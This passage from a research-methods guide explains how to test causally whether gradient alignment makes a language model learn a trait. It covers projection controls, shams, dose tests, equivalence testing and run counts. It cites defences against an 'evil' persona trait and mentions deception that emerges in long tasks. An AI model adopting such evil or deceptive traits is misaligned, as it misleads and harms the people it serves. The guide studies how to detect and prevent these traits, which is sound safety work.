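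The gradient of a real behaviour tends to lie in the few directions that most affect the model, so even a well-matched random vector differs from it. A second sham therefore subtracts a component of the same length along the gradient of an unrelated behaviour, such as a preference for formal language. If this weakens B as much as the real projection does, the effect is not specific to B's gradient.

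Several unrelated behaviours make a better control than one. Grant and colleagues ran a similar control for inoculation prompting, training on evil answers but using prompts that asked for sycophancy. The final evil score ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 across prompts, compared with about 92 without a defence. If they had used only one of those prompts, they could have concluded either that the defence was specific to evil or that it wasn't, depending on which one they chose.

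### Checking the update

A causal check that uses projection should include the measurements recommended earlier for any projection. If the cosine with a fresh trait batch barely falls, the projection left most of the alignment in place, so the trait's survival is not evidence that alignment was unimportant.

The experimenter should record the inner product of the fresh trait gradient and the actual update for each layer as well as for the whole model, because a benefit in one part of the network can hide damage in another. Applying the projection both before and after the optimizer, as Xu did, can reveal an effect that depends on the order.

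Another test is to subtract different fractions α of the aligned component in separate runs, for example 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If alignment drives the trait, subtracting a smaller fraction should leave more of the trait.

With Adam, a small dose can also reveal the kind of damage suspected in the digit experiment. Adam's step barely changes if all of a parameter's gradients shrink by the same factor. The weights of the digit outputs get their only gradient from the subtraction, so they move about as far when α is 0.1 as when it is 1. If accuracy fell to 10 per cent even at a dose of 0.1, with nine-tenths of the alignment remaining, damage to those weights would explain the drop better than the loss of alignment.

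### Changing when removal happens

Removing the component for the same number of steps early and late in training helps distinguish learning a trait from expressing it. If removing it only in the last few steps makes B vanish, the removal is probably erasing or hiding something the model had already learned. If early removal only delays B, later training can make up for the removal.

If the projection has a weak effect late in training, there may have been little alignment left to remove. In an ordinary run by Grant and colleagues, the average cosine between the negative activation gradient and the evil persona vector fell from 0.0122 at the start to −0.0041 at the end. Each run should therefore record when the projection was applied and how much it removed.

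### Keeping only the aligned component

Training only on the component of A's gradient that lies along the trait gradient tests whether that component is sufficient to produce B, but the test is easy to pass for the wrong reason. The component is a multiple of the trait gradient, so training on it is the same as training directly on the trait loss, with step sizes that depend on A. As long as the alignment is mostly positive, B will probably appear eventually.

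A causal check should test whether B appears within the original number of steps when the component keeps its natural length. Adam would invalidate this test by scaling a tiny gradient up to full-sized steps. The experimenter can avoid this by taking the component from Adam's final update or by using plain gradient descent. A control run should keep a random component of the same length, since Xu found that random directions can work as well as the chosen ones.

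### Checking that the model still learns the main task

If the projection also stops the model from learning its main task, the absence of B may be part of a general failure to learn. Many papers check this by showing no significant difference in main-task performance, but a small, noisy experiment will often show no significant difference even when the projection harms that performance.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends an equivalence test instead. The experimenter chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 2 points, and claims equal performance only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

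It also helps to measure a harmless habit that the model learns from the same data as the trait. Grant and colleagues rewrote their evil training answers in capital letters, reasoning that a selective defence should still let the model learn to write in capitals. Without a defence, 99.4 per cent of the model's text was in capitals. They set the strength of their two defences so that about half of the capitalisation remained, 54.8 per cent with inoculation prompting and 50.8 per cent with preventative steering.

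Stronger settings blocked evil almost completely, but they also blocked the capitals. Even at the chosen settings, the defences were far from selective, and part of their effect on evil may have come from weaker learning in general. The same test would work for a projection.

### How many runs are enough?

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a simulated running task, using five seeds for each. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.031, which most papers would report as a real difference, but the two algorithms actually performed equally well.

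In the digit experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was about 10.5 points. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 5-point change in accuracy, about a ninth of the trait's total rise. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If σ is the standard deviation and δ the change to detect, the number of runs in each arm is about

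n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.85 × (10.5 / 5)² ≈ 69

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

Pairing the seeds can reduce this number. Both runs in a pair start from the same parameters and use the same data in the same order, so some of the variation between seeds cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is about 69 × (1 − ρ), so pairing does not reduce the number if ρ is zero. Researchers can estimate ρ with a small pilot.

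| Goal, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point change | 17 |
| Detect a 5-point change | 69 |
| Detect a 5-point change, paired seeds with correlation 0.5 | 35 |
| Detect a 5-point change, paired seeds with correlation 0.8 | 14 |
| Detect a 5-point change as one of ten corrected comparisons | 117 |
| Show that two arms differ by less than 5 points | 93 |

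These figures use a normal approximation, so the smallest ones are too low by a run or two. The last row assumes that the true difference is zero and that the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence. Showing that removing a component made no difference larger than a given size takes more runs than detecting a difference of that size. With only three runs per arm, which is common for language models, an experiment with this much variation could reliably detect only changes of more than about 30 points.

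The unpaired figures also assume that both arms vary equally, but in the digit experiment the projected runs varied far less than the ordinary ones. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test for such cases because it allows for different spreads.

The chance of a false alarm grows with each additional comparison. If no effect is real, ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. The table uses it for the row with ten comparisons. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises choosing one main comparison in advance and correcting the others.

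For this claim, the main comparison should be between two-sided removal and its matched sham. Comparing each with ordinary training is not enough, because one difference can be significant and the other not, even when the two interventions have nearly the same effect. Testing ordinary training, removal and one sham would take 207 runs with independent seeds, or about 42 with paired runs whose results have a correlation of 0.8. The remaining controls can wait until this comparison shows an effect.

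### From results to conclusions

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Two-sided removal weakens B, the shams don't, and the model still learns its main task | Training needed the component to produce B at full strength |
| The component alone produces B at its natural length, and an equally long random component doesn't | The component was sufficient |
| Removal reaches the update but leaves B unchanged within the margin, and the component alone produces B | The component was redundant, because other parts of the gradient can also produce B |
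| The shams weaken B as much as removal does, or a random component produces B as well as the real one does | The effect is not specific to the direction |
| The effect depends on whether projection comes before or after the optimizer, or is already complete at a small dose | The effect is probably an artefact of the optimizer |
| B weakens only under one-sided removal or reversal | A push against B can suppress it, but the original push may not have taught it |
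| B, the main task and unrelated habits all weaken | The intervention caused general damage |
| B is unchanged, but so is the alignment on fresh data | The intervention failed, so the run does not test the claim |

More than one row can apply, since a component can be both needed and sufficient. The conclusions hold only for the recipe tested. For example, adding a second dataset that teaches the same trait could make a needed component redundant without changing A.

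### Limits of the check

Removing a gradient component can damage other learning even when performance on the main task looks normal. The trait gradient usually overlaps with the gradients of other skills, so subtracting part of it also changes what the model learns about those skills. Sham removals and tests with harmless habits can reveal some of this damage, but no experiment can measure every behaviour.

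The check also requires a loss for the trait before the projected run begins. This is less of a problem for explaining a trait than for preventing one, because a researcher who discovers a trait in a finished model can write a loss for it and retrain from the start. Some behaviours, such as deception that appears only during long tasks, are hard to express as a loss.

The largest models present the most basic difficulty. König and colleagues note that developers can often afford to train them only once, so researchers have to rely on cheaper substitutes. One is to continue training from a checkpoint or fine-tune the finished model, but this can measure a different effect. For example, fine-tuning on private data for several passes tends to exaggerate how much a model would leak after seeing the data once in pretraining.

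### What smaller runs can replace

A smaller model is enough for finding bugs, choosing doses and margins, checking whether an effect depends on the optimizer, and getting a first estimate of the variation between seeds. It can't be used to measure how large the effect is in the full model or to study a trait that appears only in larger models. König and colleagues point out that establishing whether results from small runs carry over to a larger scale takes at least some experiments on larger models.

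The results of small runs can also depend on their settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a text dataset. Slightly increasing the learning rate changed which version produced the better model. They then used the small model to rank 23 datasets. With a very low learning rate, its ranking had a rank correlation above 0.95 with that of a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

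Using a very low learning rate in a small run would bias a test of gradient alignment, because it makes curvature less important relative to the first-order effect. Alignment could then seem to matter more than it does in a large run at a normal rate. The small run should use several learning rates, including one at which curvature matters about as much as it does in the large model.

Putting several experiments in one training run also saves computation. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed only 1.8 per cent of the data and reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. To check whether the experiments affected one another, the researchers continued training from existing checkpoints and found negligible interactions.

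To test the effect of removing data, a researcher could invent many small traits, include the training data for a random half of them, and compare the two halves within one run. This design suits projection less well, because every projection changes parameters that all the traits share, and the researcher would have to compute a separate gradient for each trait at every step.

Developers who can train a model only once have two practical options, one-step tests and short branches. Both require saved optimizer states as well as parameters, so developers have to plan for them before training starts. Running the same branches in a smaller model shows whether the two models respond alike over those stretches. If they do, full-length projections in the smaller model become better evidence about the large one, though they can't rule out a difference that builds up over the whole run.
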